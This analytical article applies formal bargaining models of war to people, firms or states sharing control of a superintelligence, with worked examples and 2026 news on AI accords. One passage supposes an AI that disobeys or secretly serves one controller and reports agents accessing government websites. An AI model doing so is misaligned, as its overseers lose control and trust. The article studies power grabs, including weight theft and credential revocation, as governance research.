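# Conflict and Bargaining Failure Among Parties Who Share Control of a Superintelligence

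## What it means to share command of a superintelligence

Shared control of a superintelligence is an arrangement in which several people, companies or states jointly hold the authority to direct one AI system far more capable than any human. Its study draws on AI governance and political science. As in older forms of shared power, each partner might do better without the others, and each knows that the others are aware of this.

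A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, including strategy and research. Politicians have recently used the term more loosely. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported in September 2026 that, according to the White House, the American and Chinese leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". An agreement on "super intelligence" may therefore not involve systems this capable.

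A co-controller is a person, company or state that holds part of the authority to direct one AI system. A faction is one or more co-controllers acting together against the others. A party has sole control when it can direct the system and the others can neither direct nor stop it. If a partner loses every vote but can still cut the power to the data centre, the party that outvotes that partner does not yet have sole control.

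### What the partners hold

Command over an AI system consists of four things, and a party can hold one without the rest.

- **The model's weights.** These are the numbers, many billions of them in a large model, that training produces and that determine how the system responds. A copy of the weights on suitable hardware is a working copy of the system. Copying also leaves the original in place, so the other partners may not notice a theft. A partner who leaves with a copy has gained a second system, which is a different thing from a larger share of the first.
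- **The computers.** Weights do nothing until chips run them. Whoever operates the data centres can ration the system or switch it off, and whoever makes the chips can limit how much of it runs next year.
- **The right to change its instructions or training.** Developers write down how a system should behave, in a document that they call a constitution or a model specification, and train the system to fit it. That document can also settle whose orders count. A faction that can rewrite it alone could strike its partners off the list of people whom the system obeys.
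- **The right to give orders.** This is the part that partners would use every day and the part that a charter would most naturally divide into votes. It is also the least secure, since it is worth only as much as the other three allow.

Partners might hold all four jointly or split them. Suppose a company keeps the weights and a state owns the data centres. Either can then stop the system regardless of their contract, at least until the company finds other computers or the state obtains a copy of the weights.

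All of this assumes that the AI obeys whoever validly commands it. The assumption separates conflict among the humans from the danger that the system pursues its own ends, but nothing guarantees that it holds. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) recounts that OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that its agents had accessed websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission. If the AI does not obey, a faction could win the struggle for command and still be unable to control it. If the AI secretly serves one partner, the other partners' votes and keys are worth much less than they believe.

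### Three forms of shared command

The smallest form of shared command is an inner circle within one company or government, such as a chief executive, a board and a few large shareholders, or a head of government and a handful of officials. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a research note by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, considers the company version. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can do most of the intellectual work that people do, and so a stage on the way to superintelligence. A privately built AGI would by default follow either the chief executive or the company's governance rules. MacAskill and Hadshar warn that even under the rules, the chief executive could outwit the board, collude with it and the largest shareholders, or ignore the board once the AGI exists. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) calls for detailed response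 plans for "internal power grabs", which it lists alongside the theft of model weights and threats of military action.

In the second form, a company shares command with a state. The company has the weights and the engineers, while the state has the police and the army. Forethought observes that a government starts with far more hard power than any company, can monitor the company, and can take it over, or threaten to, when its strength becomes obvious. The state's share of command may therefore not appear in any contract. Recent agreements between governments and AI firms stop well short of joint command. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary commitment of September 2026 on internal controls, audits and board oversight. According to Görgen, the accord names no public authority that would receive reports or impose sanctions.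 The US government signed the accord, but it gives the government none of the four components.

The third form is a consortium of states. Its members would bring several armies and perhaps the entire semiconductor supply chain, which would leave fewer outsiders able to resist. It is also the form in which a dispute between members could most readily become an actual war. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, MacAskill tentatively favours an international project over the other feasible options, though he worries about slow decisions and concentrated power.

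No public account up to early December 2026 shows several states jointly commanding a frontier system, one of the most capable of its day. The closest case is a planned public-private research venture, which the French presidency announced on 2 December in *Europe Launches EFAI* (Élysée, 2026). Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) reports that seven European countries back the project, a non-profit laboratory that would combine public computing time with €800 million of private commitments over five years. The laboratory has not opened, and the partners do not yet have a frontier model whose control they could dispute. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts initial funding at over €1 billion and the start of operations in the second quarter of 2027.

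Other agreements from the same months leave each state in command of whatever AI systems it has. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) covers a declaration by the United States and nine partners, including the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea and India. The signatories promise to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology and to protect ports, energy and networks. These measures concern the inputs to command, above all the computers. Washington and Beijing have agreed on even less. VOA reported that an emergency channel for serious AI incidents, which the two sides had discussed in September, was not yet working in mid-November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* describes an understanding that no major military operation should start without human involvement.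 This limits how each state uses its own AI, and the US Treasury Secretary said in the same interview that competition would continue.

### Why a seat on the board might be political power

Forethought argues that the board of the first AGI project could become a de facto world government.

If the builders can make the system do what they intend, they must choose what to write in its constitution. Someone must also decide the cases that the text leaves unclear and approve any amendment. The project's governing board is the obvious candidate, so by default the board has final authority over how the system behaves and how the systems that this one builds behave.

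Next, suppose that AGI speeds up AI research so much that superintelligence follows quickly (an "intelligence explosion"). The project might then pull so far ahead that nobody outside it could check its power. MacAskill and Hadshar write that it might automate more than 99 per cent of the economy, quickly raise an army, disarm other military powers without bloodshed, and use sabotage, persuasion or force to stop rivals from building their own superintelligence. For a time, the project would decide what happens to everyone else. It would also decide whether to hand power back, by publishing the weights or giving them to elected leaders.

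The second step is the doubtful one. The note calls the list of feats speculative and describes itself as a work in progress. It also allows that bottlenecks could slow everything down and competitors could soon catch up. How far the project pulls ahead depends on how fast progress is, how long it lasts, and how little the project needs from outsiders. A country that supplies essential chip-making components could threaten to withhold them unless it receives the weights. Other countries could threaten war. By this reasoning, a private company is the least likely of the builders to end up governing, because its own government would step in first. A consortium has the best chance, because fewer strong outsiders would be left to object.

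The argument matters for relations among co-controllers even if it is only partly right. A board with far less power than a world government could still make decisions about armies and economies, which is enough to make a seat on it worth fighting for.

Today a court can reverse a boardroom coup, and the police can enforce the ruling. If the board commands a system stronger than the court and the police, no one can reverse the coup or enforce a ruling against it. Political scientists know this condition from relations between states. As James Fearon wrote in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the prospect of reprisal by the central government makes organised violence very dangerous within a well-ordered country, but no agency can credibly threaten reprisal between countries. Co-controllers of a superintelligence might start out under a government that can punish them and outgrow its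 power to do so, which is why a theory of war is useful for understanding what may look like a dispute among directors.

### Why fighting is a puzzle

The lack of a higher authority explains why nothing prevents a fight, but not why anyone would start one. Fighting destroys things, and the parties know this in advance. They could agree now on the division they expect a fight to produce, and keep what the fight would have destroyed. Fearon takes why parties fight anyway as the central puzzle about war, and the bargaining model of war is a way to state it exactly.

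Let two co-controllers, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1, which stands for full authority over the system and everything that comes with it. If they fight, the winner takes the whole prize, and A wins with probability 0.6. The fight costs each of them 0.1, in wrecked data centres, lost months or lost lives. Before the fight, A can expect

0.6 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.5

and B can expect

0.4 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.3.

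Together they expect 0.8 from a prize worth 1, and a settlement saves the 0.2 that fighting would waste. A gains from any settlement that gives it more than 0.5, and B gains from any that leaves it more than 0.3, which means less than 0.7 for A. Both sides therefore do better than fighting if A's share falls between 0.5 and 0.7, which is called the bargaining range. If p is A's chance of winning and the costs of fighting are c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub>, the range runs from p − c<sub>A</sub> to p + c<sub>B</sub>, provided that neither side is risk-seeking and the prize can be divided finely enough.

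An equal split, which many founders of a joint project would write into its charter, is at the very edge of the range in this example because it gives A exactly what A expects from a fight. If A's chance of winning rises to 0.7, A expects 0.6 from fighting, and the equal split no longer deters A. In the lecture notes *Causes of War*, Slantchev (2005) makes the general point that force shapes a settlement even when nobody uses it, because no party will accept less than it expects to win by fighting. The same pressure would apply to formal votes on a board. A charter can assign votes in any proportion, but a co-controller whose share is less than it expects to gain by seizing control has a reason to try.

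The odds of winning determine where the range lies, and the costs of fighting determine how wide it is. Fearon measures those costs relative to the value of what the parties stand to win, so the same loss counts for less when the stakes are higher. Losing a data centre would matter a great deal in a commercial dispute but very little in a contest for world government. A superintelligence that could disarm opponents without bloodshed would reduce the costs further. At a cost of 0.01 each, the range in the example shrinks to shares between 0.59 and 0.61. A deal still exists, but the parties would have to judge their relative strength almost perfectly to find it.

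So the model predicts that informed, rational partners always have something better to do than fight, and the work lies in explaining why they might fight anyway. Fearon's article offers three explanations that have become standard:

- A commitment problem arises when a deal that is good for everyone fails because one party would later gain by breaking it and nothing can stop that party.
- Private information leads to fighting when each party knows things about its own strength or intentions that the others do not, and has reason to misreport them.
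- Indivisibility means that the prize cannot be split in a way that falls inside the bargaining range, an explanation that Fearon himself finds the least convincing and that Powell (2006) disputes, arguing that a range exists even then.

This theory usually treats shared control as a remedy. Slantchev imagines two states that both want a territory whose value lies mostly in a single oil well. They cannot divide the well, but they can set up a joint company and split the profits, and then neither has cause to fight. Partners in a superintelligence would already have the equivalent of a joint company, but if the system became more powerful than every court and army, no outsider could make them honour the terms of their agreement.

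## Why a bargain fails when promises cannot bind

When no outsider can enforce an agreement, a commitment problem can make it fail. Fearon describes three situations in which such problems lead states to war: one side is about to become stronger, the side that strikes first has a large advantage, or what they are bargaining over is a source of strength. In all three, the parties know each other's strength and motives perfectly, and those motives do not change.

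Among co-controllers, the equivalent of war is a seizure that the other partners resist.

### A partner who is about to grow stronger

Suppose a state and a company share command of a system that is still under construction. Today the state could send in the police and seize the data centres. Both sides expect that in a year the company's engineers will be so much better at handling the system than the state's officials that a seizure would probably fail. The company may sincerely promise to keep sharing equally, but nothing would stop it from demanding more next year, and the state would then have to accept less. The state may therefore prefer to seize the data centres now. When the same problem leads one state to attack another, Fearon calls it preventive war.

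His model shows how large the coming change must be for bargaining to fail. Let A be the partner whose position is improving and B the other. Full authority over the system is worth 1 per period, forever, and a gain that arrives one period later is worth only δ times as much, where δ is between 0 and 1. Permanent full authority is therefore worth 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ). In each period A demands a share, and B either accepts or fights. The winner of a fight has full authority from then on. Fighting causes B a loss of c, measured in the same units. A would win a fight with probability p<sub>1</sub> today and with the higher probability p<sub>2</sub> from the next period on.

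The solution works backwards from the second period. A's odds have then stopped changing, and A can push B down to the point where B is just willing to accept. B's position from then on is worth what a fight would give it:

(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)/(1 − δ) − c.

In the first period A wants to keep B from attacking, but the most it can hand over is the whole of that period's prize, which is 1. Waiting is therefore worth at most

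1 + δ[(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)/(1 − δ) − c]

to B, while attacking at once is worth

(1 − p<sub>1</sub>)/(1 − δ) − c.

B attacks if the last amount is larger than the one before it. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) and cancelling terms leaves Fearon's condition:

δp<sub>2</sub> − p<sub>1</sub> > c(1 − δ)².

With δ = 0.9, c = 1 and p<sub>1</sub> = 0.5, the whole future is worth 10, and B loses a tenth of that by fighting. The right-hand side is 0.01, so B attacks if p<sub>2</sub> exceeds 0.51/0.9, or about 0.57. B can expect 5 − 1 = 4 from fighting now. If A's chance of winning will rise to 0.6 and B waits, A will demand 0.7 of the prize in every later period. B's remaining 0.3 is worth 2.7 today, so even with the entire prize of the current period B gets only 3.7, and it attacks. If A's chance will rise only to 0.55, waiting is worth up to 4.15, and B does not attack.

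So a shift of seven percentage points is enough to start a fight that both sides know to be wasteful. That figure owes a lot to one assumption, however. A makes take-it-or-leave-it demands, and so keeps everything that the two save by not fighting. Baliga and Sjöström (2024), in a survey that is also called *Causes of War*, derive a condition that holds however the parties negotiate. No peaceful course exists if

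(δp<sub>2</sub> − p<sub>1</sub>)/(1 − δ) > c<sub>B</sub> + δc<sub>A</sub>,

where c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub> are the two sides' costs. With a cost of 1 for each side and the other numbers unchanged, the threshold rises from 0.57 to about 0.77. Between the two figures, peace depends on who can dictate terms after the shift. A weakening partner who can still bargain hard next year has less reason to fight this year. Fearon makes a related point about B: if B could commit itself to fight next year rather than accept A's larger demands, its bargaining position would not decline, and it would have no need to attack today.

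The speed of the change matters more than its final size. Suppose A's chance of winning climbs from 0.5 to 0.95 in nine steps of five points, one per period. None of these steps meets Fearon's condition, so B never attacks. In the first period, B can demand 0.85 of the prize as compensation for the first step, but by the end it has nothing. The absence of conflict in a shared project would therefore be weak evidence that its weaker members are safe.

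A sudden shift is dangerous because B is about to lose a share of everything to come, and A can compensate B only out of the present period, which is short compared with the future. A could add other assets, such as cash, or borrow to pay B. But Baliga and Sjöström note that a lender would have to trust A to repay, so borrowing runs into the same problem. Cash would also be poor compensation if B doubts that money will keep its value once a superintelligence runs much of the economy.

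Inside a project, power could shift quickly for ordinary reasons. One partner's staff may use a new version of the system for planning and research months before the others see it. A new data centre may open on one partner's territory and take over most of the running copies. In a consortium, the member that supplies essential chip-making equipment loses leverage as the other members fill their data centres. An administrator can change access permissions in an afternoon, while raising an army takes years. Any estimate of how much these changes would alter the odds in a struggle is a guess. The sums above show only that the change need not be large for a bargain to fail.

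Fearon thinks that preventive motives are more common and more important than fear of an imminent attack, and he quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's judgement that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. In 1914 German leaders worried about the growth of Russian military power. Even if they expected no invasion, a stronger Russia could push harder in the Balkans and Austria would have to give way. Russia might have wished to promise restraint, but Fearon thinks such a promise was too plainly unenforceable to be worth proposing. Yet German leaders also seem to have hoped at the start of the crisis that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia. Fearon concludes that the preventive motive made Germany more willing to risk war but probably did not cause the war alone.

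The partners might avoid this problem by bargaining over the coming shift in power itself. A rising state can cancel a weapons programme, and a rising co-controller can give the others the same access that it has. Fearon accepts this possibility. In his model, the rising side may want to give away some of its new strength because doing so may save it from attack. In the example, A would get 4 from a fight and could get 6 from a peaceful settlement in which its chance of winning rose only to 0.56. He gives the same explanation for the old European practice of "compensation", in which a state that gained territory allowed its rivals matching gains.

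This remedy could work better for an AI project than for an alliance of armies, because software access is easy to extend and A can give B the same tools while keeping its own. But B has to be able to check that the tools are the same and that A's engineers have kept nothing back. Experience with the system is also harder to transfer than access. And some transfers would suddenly make B stronger than A, so A would then have reason to fear B.

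### An advantage for whoever moves first

A partner may also attack first because it fears being attacked. Fearon illustrates this with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back but prefers living in peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can make a binding promise not to shoot the other in the back.

Let p<sub>f</sub> be A's chance of winning if A strikes first, and p<sub>s</sub> its chance if B does. If A's peaceful share is x, A has no reason to attack as long as

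x ≥ p<sub>f</sub> − c<sub>A</sub>.

B's share is 1 − x and its chance of winning with a first strike is 1 − p<sub>s</sub>, so B has no reason to attack as long as

x ≤ p<sub>s</sub> + c<sub>B</sub>.

A share that satisfies both exists only if p<sub>f</sub> − p<sub>s</sub> is no larger than c<sub>A</sub> + c<sub>B</sub>. That is, the advantage of striking first over being struck first must not exceed the two sides' combined losses from fighting.

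Suppose each partner wins with probability 0.8 if it attacks first and 0.2 if it attacks second, and each loses the equivalent of 0.1 of the prize by fighting. A surprise attack then gives the attacker an expected 0.7 of the prize, so each partner needs at least that much to stay peaceful. Together they would need 1.4 times the prize. An equal split is better for both than an open fight at even odds, which would give each of them 0.4, but they cannot sustain it because either would gain more from a surprise attack.

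Repeated dealings do not help here. Among traders who meet every week, a cheat expects the others to punish him later, but a gunslinger who has lost cannot punish anyone. Baliga and Sjöström make the same point about preventive war. The loser drops out of the game, so the more the players care about the future, the more they value getting rid of an opponent for good. A co-controller who has lost every key and every copy of the weights cannot punish anyone either.

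Command over an AI system might give the first mover an unusually large advantage. A partner with administrator rights could revoke everyone else's credentials and use the system while the others tried to regain access. This advantage depends more on design than one that comes from terrain. If changes to access took effect only after a week's notice, or if a different partner held the power switch, the second mover would have a better chance of winning. If the first and second movers' chances were 0.55 and 0.45 instead of 0.8 and 0.2, any share for A between 0.45 and 0.55 would hold.

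"Offensive advantage" has other meanings, and Fearon shows that they have different effects. If attacking simply takes fewer resources than defending, the range of stable settlements narrows but does not vanish. If new technology makes total victory and total defeat more likely and a draw less likely, peace may even become easier, because parties who care most about survival will avoid that gamble. A struggle over a superintelligence would probably be close to all or nothing, so cautious partners might accept shares that they would reject in a milder dispute.

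Fearon also doubts that the extreme case has ever caused a war. European leaders in July 1914 apparently believed that striking first gave a great advantage, but he finds none who argued that one side would always attack whatever the diplomats agreed. Such an argument would have been odd, since they had been at peace with the same weapons. He thinks it more plausible that first-strike advantages shrink the range of workable deals and so make every other bargaining problem worse. In the example with costs of 0.1 each and even odds, the range is 0.2 wide when moving first makes no difference. If a side's chance of winning is 0.55 when it strikes first and 0.45 when it strikes second, the range shrinks to 0.1.

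His argument from experience would not reassure co-controllers much, because they would have no long peace with the same technology to look back on. Each new version of the system could enlarge the first mover's advantage, so ten peaceful years under a weaker version would be little evidence about the next one. If both partners could foresee when that advantage would exceed the costs of fighting, each would have a reason to move shortly before then.

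### Concessions that make the other side stronger

When a partner threatens to leave or to fight, the natural response is to offer it something. Money may settle the matter, but a right over the system strengthens the partner's position in the next negotiation, where it can ask for more.

Fearon's example is the Winter War of 1939. The Soviet Union wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finnish government refused, largely because it expected him to use the islands to press for further concessions. Stalin could not credibly promise to stop there, and the two countries fought a costly war that Fearon says both clearly wished to avoid. Fearon says only that this inability to commit may have contributed to the war, and adds that each side's private information also hampered the bargaining.

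Baliga and Sjöström call this "Ethelred's trap", after the English king who tried to buy off Danish invaders. In a version of their example, B's chance of winning a fight is 0.5 plus 0.4 times the share of the prize it already holds, and a fight costs each side 0.1 of the prize. B starts with a share of 0.1, so its chance of winning is 0.54 and it expects 0.44 from fighting. B would therefore rather fight than keep its present share. A expects 0.36 from fighting, so it would let B have a share of up to 0.64 to avoid a fight.

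If B's strength were fixed, any share for B between 0.44 and 0.64 would settle the dispute. But B grows stronger as its share grows. With a share of 0.64, B would win a fight with probability 0.756 and expect 0.656 from fighting, which is more than it holds. B would need at least two-thirds of the prize to be content, and A will not concede that much, so no division is acceptable both to A now and to B afterwards.

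The parties can escape this trap if A can concede in small pieces, a result Baliga and Sjöström attribute to Fearon's (1996) *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*. If B accepts each piece and stays peaceful until A can offer the next, each concession secures one period of peace. With the same numbers and δ = 0.9, B's share rises from 0.10 to 0.17, then to 0.24, and gradually approaches two-thirds. A ends up with a third of the prize, but it does better than by fighting at the start, because it keeps the larger share in the early periods and both sides avoid the losses of war.

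One of two conditions that have to hold is that B cannot attack at once with what it has just received. Baliga and Sjöström point out that a delay can substitute for a promise. If new resources take a period to turn into military strength, B cannot use the latest piece before A offers another. Conquered land takes time to yield soldiers, but a copy of the weights is useful as soon as it runs on suitable hardware, so there might be no such delay between partners in an AI project.

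Conceding step by step also fails if even the smallest possible concession causes a jump in power. Suppose B would win a fight with probability 0.5 without a certain right and 0.8 with it, and the right comes with 0.3 of the prize. Without the right, B gets less than 3 over the whole future, while a fight would give it 4, so B will fight unless A grants the right. If A grants it, B can count on at least 7 from the next period on. That leaves A with at most 3.7, even if it keeps all of the current period's prize, whereas fighting at once would give it 4. So they fight, although fighting reduces their combined total from 10 to 8.

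Co-controllers could trade some rights in small amounts, such as one per cent more of the computing time or a slightly larger share of the revenue. Other rights are hard to grant in part, such as a working copy of the weights, the authority to rewrite the system's instructions without the others' approval, or a veto over rule changes. The other partners also could not take back a veto without its holder's consent. The safest concessions would improve a partner's life without improving its position in a fight, but a partner that feels insecure is likely to want concessions that strengthen its position.

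### What the three cases have in common

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) argues that all three situations share the same mechanism, a large and rapid shift in the distribution of power. In the preventive case, the shift comes with the passage of time. In the pre-emptive case, it comes from who moves first, and in the case of concessions, from the settlement itself.

The algebra bears him out. Express each side's cost of fighting as a share of the whole future prize, which makes it 0.1 in the examples above. When the parties give the future nearly as much weight as the present, the general condition for preventive war reduces to

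p<sub>2</sub> − p<sub>1</sub> > c<sub>A</sub> + c<sub>B</sub>.

The same condition for war applies to a concession that causes a jump, with the recipient's chances of winning before and after the concession replacing p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub>. The pre-emptive condition compares p<sub>f</sub> − p<sub>s</sub> with the two sides' combined cost of fighting. In each case, a deal becomes impossible if one side's chance of winning can change by more than that combined cost. If each side's cost is 0.1, the limit is twenty percentage points. If an AI system made fighting nearly costless, almost any change would make a deal impossible.

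For anyone drafting the rules of a shared project, whether the partners' relative strength could shift sharply is a more useful test than whether they are equal. Unequal partners can keep a bargain if their relative strength is stable, but even a bargain between equals may fail if a single decision or new model could put one of them far ahead.

Most formal work before Powell's article explained war by what each side did not know about the other. Powell argues that such explanations often account poorly for long conflicts and give an odd reading of some historical cases. In all the examples above, both sides know every number, so opening the logs and accounts to every partner would not solve the problem of promises that cannot bind, though it would remove some other causes of conflict.

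The article also gives a reason for fighting that does not require power to shift. Deterring an attack is a recurring expense, which can add up to more than the one-time cost of eliminating the opponent. Suppose each of two co-controllers spends a fraction m of every period's prize on guards, auditors and spare equipment, purely for protection against the other. With δ = 0.9, peace leaves them 10 − 20m between them. A fight that costs each of them 1 leaves 8, because the winner no longer needs guards. If m exceeds 0.1, no division makes both better off than fighting. Safeguards against seizure could therefore give the co-controllers a reason to attempt it, if the safeguards were expensive enough.

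### Separate systems and shared systems

The preventive argument applies most directly to rival states building separate AI systems. A state close to superintelligence could promise never to use it against anyone. But if the system let that state disarm every other country, nobody could hold the state to its promise. A rival that foresees this has a reason to sabotage or bomb the project while it still can.

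The conclusion depends on the leader gaining a large and sudden advantage. If other states would catch up within months, or if their nuclear weapons would still deter the leader, the shift might be too small to justify an attack. War would also do far more damage than in the examples above. If two nuclear powers each expect damage worth more than half the value of the prize, their combined damage exceeds 1, and no shift in the odds can be that large. The argument is strongest where the attacker expects little damage from attacking, as it might with covert sabotage.

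Co-controllers are in a partly better position than rivals in a race. Any advance by one rival changes the balance between them, but a better shared system need not change the partners' relative strength, provided that every partner gets the same use of it. Technical progress then threatens outsiders more than it threatens the partners, and the partners' quarrels would be about unequal access.

Three other differences between co-controllers and rival states make a bargain more likely to fail. A co-controller can hope to take the system intact, whereas a state that attacks a rival's project from outside will probably destroy much of what it wants. Co-controllers also work close together, on the same machines and often in the same buildings, which favours whoever moves first. Finally, an expelled co-controller may be left with nothing, while a state that falls behind in a race still has its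 own laboratory.

If rivals decide to merge their projects, the transition itself shifts power between them. Baliga and Sjöström cite Barbara Walter's observation that the sides in a civil war, unlike two states that make peace, cannot both keep their own armies after a settlement. The rebels have to disarm before they find out whether the government will keep its word. Legal protection for the minority helps only as long as the majority cannot overturn it. Partition would let both sides stay armed, but they would have to maintain two armies and might enter an arms race. Two AI developers that agree to replace their separate systems with a joint one would face much the same choice. The developer that hosts the joint system gains power when the other shuts down its own, and the other has to decide whether to shut down before it can know what the host will do.

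## Permanent advantage and control that cannot be divided

Most of these breakdowns begin with a change in the partners' relative strength. The cost of guards is an exception, since it can give equal partners a motive for conflict even when neither expects to become stronger than the other. How strong this motive is depends on how much the partners choose to spend on protection and how long they expect to keep doing so.

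*Economics of Conflict* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2007) reviews a model of the choice between settling and fighting that Garfinkel and Skaperdas first published in 2000. A settlement leaves both sides able to threaten each other again, while a fight can permanently remove one side and leave the winner with no one to guard against. If winning today makes a side stronger in the future, sides that care more about the future are more likely to fight.

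### When a long future supports cooperation

This seems to contradict a well-known result about repeated games, in which the same players face the same choice again and again. In these games, players who value the future more can sustain more forms of cooperation. Garfinkel and Skaperdas trace work on this result back to Robert Axelrod in 1984.

In a standard example, two partners each decide in every period whether to share or cheat. Each gets 3 if both share and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Suppose each partner shares until the other cheats, and from then on always cheats. As before, a gain that comes one period later is worth δ times as much. Sharing forever is worth 3/(1 − δ), and cheating is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Sharing is at least as good if δ is 0.5 or more, because a more patient partner gives more weight to the later losses from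 retaliation.

Now suppose that a partner who cheats can lock the other out for good and collect 5 in every period from then on. Cheating is then worth 5/(1 − δ), which exceeds the 3/(1 − δ) from cooperating however patient the partners are, and the difference grows as δ rises. This result differs from the earlier one because the victim of a betrayal can no longer retaliate, which was also the difference between the gunslingers and the weekly traders.

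Skaperdas (2006) points out in *Bargaining versus Fighting* that the repeated-game result shows only that cooperation is possible. In the example, two partners who each expect the other to cheat will cheat in every period, however much they care about the future. He also thinks cooperative strategies require some trust, which adversaries would find hard to maintain when they cannot enforce a disarmament agreement.

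### Guns and butter

In the model, two partners each start with resources R, which they divide between "guns" and "butter". For co-controllers, guns would be whatever improves a partner's chances in a struggle over the system, such as its own security staff or a reserve of computers. Butter is the useful output. If the partners have G<sub>1</sub> and G<sub>2</sub> guns, the first wins a fight with probability

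G<sub>1</sub>/(G<sub>1</sub> + G<sub>2</sub>).

The parties first choose how much to spend on guns, and the rest of their resources go into a common pool of butter. They then either divide the pool or fight over it. If they fight, only a fraction φ of the pool survives, and the winner takes all of what is left.

Suppose first that there is only one period. Partners who expect to fight each put half their resources into guns. That leaves a pool of R, of which φR survives the fight. Each partner has an even chance of winning it, so each expects φR/2.

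Partners who expect to settle still arm, because guns improve their bargaining position. If they split the savings from not fighting equally, each spends φR/(1 + φ) on guns and ends up with R/(1 + φ) of butter. With R = 100 and φ = 0.9, each gets about 53 from a settlement, compared with 45 from a fight, but still spends about 47 of its 100 units on guns.

The comparison can change if there is a second period and each partner's resources in it depend on what it took home in the first. Let one unit of payoff today become γ units of resources tomorrow. Assume that both partners have already armed equally, so that the cost of today's guns is the same whatever they do next, and count half of today's pool as 1. If they settle, each gets 1 today and starts tomorrow with γ. Tomorrow they have to arm again, which leaves each with the fraction 1/(1 + φ) of its resources. A settlement is therefore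 worth

1 + δγ/(1 + φ).

If they fight, each has an even chance of taking 2φ today. The winner has 2φγ tomorrow and needs no guns, because there is no opponent. The loser has nothing in either period. A fight is therefore worth

φ + δγφ

on average. Fighting is better if the second amount is larger than the first. Collecting the terms with δγ on one side and multiplying by 1 + φ gives

δγ(φ² + φ − 1) > 1 − φ².

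The bracket is positive only if φ is above about 0.62. In that case fighting is better when

δγ > (1 − φ²)/(φ² + φ − 1).

If φ is below 0.62, a fight destroys more of tomorrow's consumption goods than another round of arming would use up, and no amount of patience makes fighting worthwhile. If φ = 0.9, so that a fight destroys a tenth of the pool, fighting is worthwhile only if δγ exceeds about 0.27. If φ = 0.8, δγ has to exceed 0.82.

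These conditions are easy to meet. With δ = 0.9 and γ = 1, both partners prefer to fight as long as fighting destroys less than about 21 per cent of the pool. If they could reinvest the system's output well enough to raise γ to 3, they would accept a loss of up to 30 per cent. If a superintelligence could disarm an opponent without damaging anything, φ would be close to 1 and the threshold close to zero.

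The result does not depend on reinvestment. In Garfinkel and Skaperdas's 2007 version, second-period resources are the same whatever the partners did in the first period, except that a fight permanently reduces them. With the contest function used here, fighting is better at φ = 0.9 if the partners value the second period at more than 0.29 times the first. At φ = 0.8, they must value it slightly more than the first. These thresholds are close to the earlier 0.27 and 0.82, though somewhat more favourable to peace.

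In that version, the choice to fight also depends on how decisive a lead in guns is. If the partners value the two periods equally, they fight when more than 80 per cent of the prize would survive the fight. That threshold rises to 89 per cent if a lead is less decisive, so that the odds depend on the square roots of G<sub>1</sub> and G<sub>2</sub>. Partners arm less in peacetime when extra guns improve their odds less, so they have less to save by getting rid of each other.

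According to Garfinkel and Skaperdas, a similar result holds even if the loser survives with far fewer resources than the winner. The argument holds only if the partners cannot enforce a long-term limit on arms. If they could abolish future guns, settling would be worth 1 + δγ, which always exceeds φ(1 + δγ). Garfinkel and Syropoulos summarise later work with several periods as showing that arming to gain leverage in negotiations can prevent war in the short run, but long-run commitment problems can still undermine peace.

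The model also has only two sides. If a third co-controller remained after the fight, or a rival project existed elsewhere, the winner would still need guns and would save less.

### The cost of watching each other

Slantchev's 2005 lecture lists the costs of peace as a separate cause of war, alongside asymmetric information, promises that parties later want to break, and indivisibility. Adding these costs to the bargaining model shows why. In the earlier example, A has a 0.6 chance of winning and war costs each side 0.1, so the bargaining range runs from 0.5 to 0.7. Suppose keeping the peace also costs each side k, which is everything it will ever spend on guarding, as a fraction of the whole prize. A then needs a share of at least 0.5 + k, and B will concede at most 0.7 − k. With k = 0.04, the range shrinks to between 0.54 and 0.66. Above k = 0.1, there is no bargaining range, which is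 the case Powell describes.

This treats k as fixed, but the partners decide how much to spend on guarding, and Skaperdas shows that patience can make them spend more. In his model the dispute can go on indefinitely. A fight settles it for good, but permanently reduces the value of the prize to a fraction φ. In peace, the partners buy guns anew in every period. Both prefer to fight if

φ/(1 − φ) > 2(1 − δ)/δ.

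With δ = 0.5, they fight only if fighting would destroy less than a third of the prize, whereas with δ = 0.9 they fight even if the prize would permanently lose 80 per cent of its value. This is because a partner's bargaining position in each period depends on its chance of winning the prize for the entire future, and patient partners will give up a great deal to improve that chance. At δ = 0.9 and φ = 0.2, each partner spends half of every period's prize on guns during peace, so neither has anything left to enjoy.

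The model's exact figures should not be trusted much. If fighting is less destructive, the partners spend more on guns every period than the prize is worth, which no real partner could keep up. The model also makes them buy all their equipment again each period, though most equipment lasts longer than that. These objections do not undermine the broader result that patient partners compete harder for position, so peace costs them more.

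The rule for dividing the prize also affects how much the partners spend on guns. In a one-period version of the model, Skaperdas lets each partner's share depend partly on its guns and partly on an equal split. Each partner spends a quarter of the prize on guns if shares exactly match the odds of winning, but has no bargaining reason to arm if each gets half regardless of strength. By the same logic, a charter that fixed the co-controllers' shares in advance would greatly reduce what they spend competing for a stronger position.

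But that calculation assumes that the partners will settle. If neither had any guns, a partner who bought a few before the other could respond would be almost certain to win a fight. With φ = 0.9, that partner could take nearly 0.9 of the prize instead of half. In the same model, the temptation to arm and attack disappears only once each partner spends about a tenth of the prize on guns. A charter can therefore reduce what the partners spend on guarding against each other, but cannot eliminate it.

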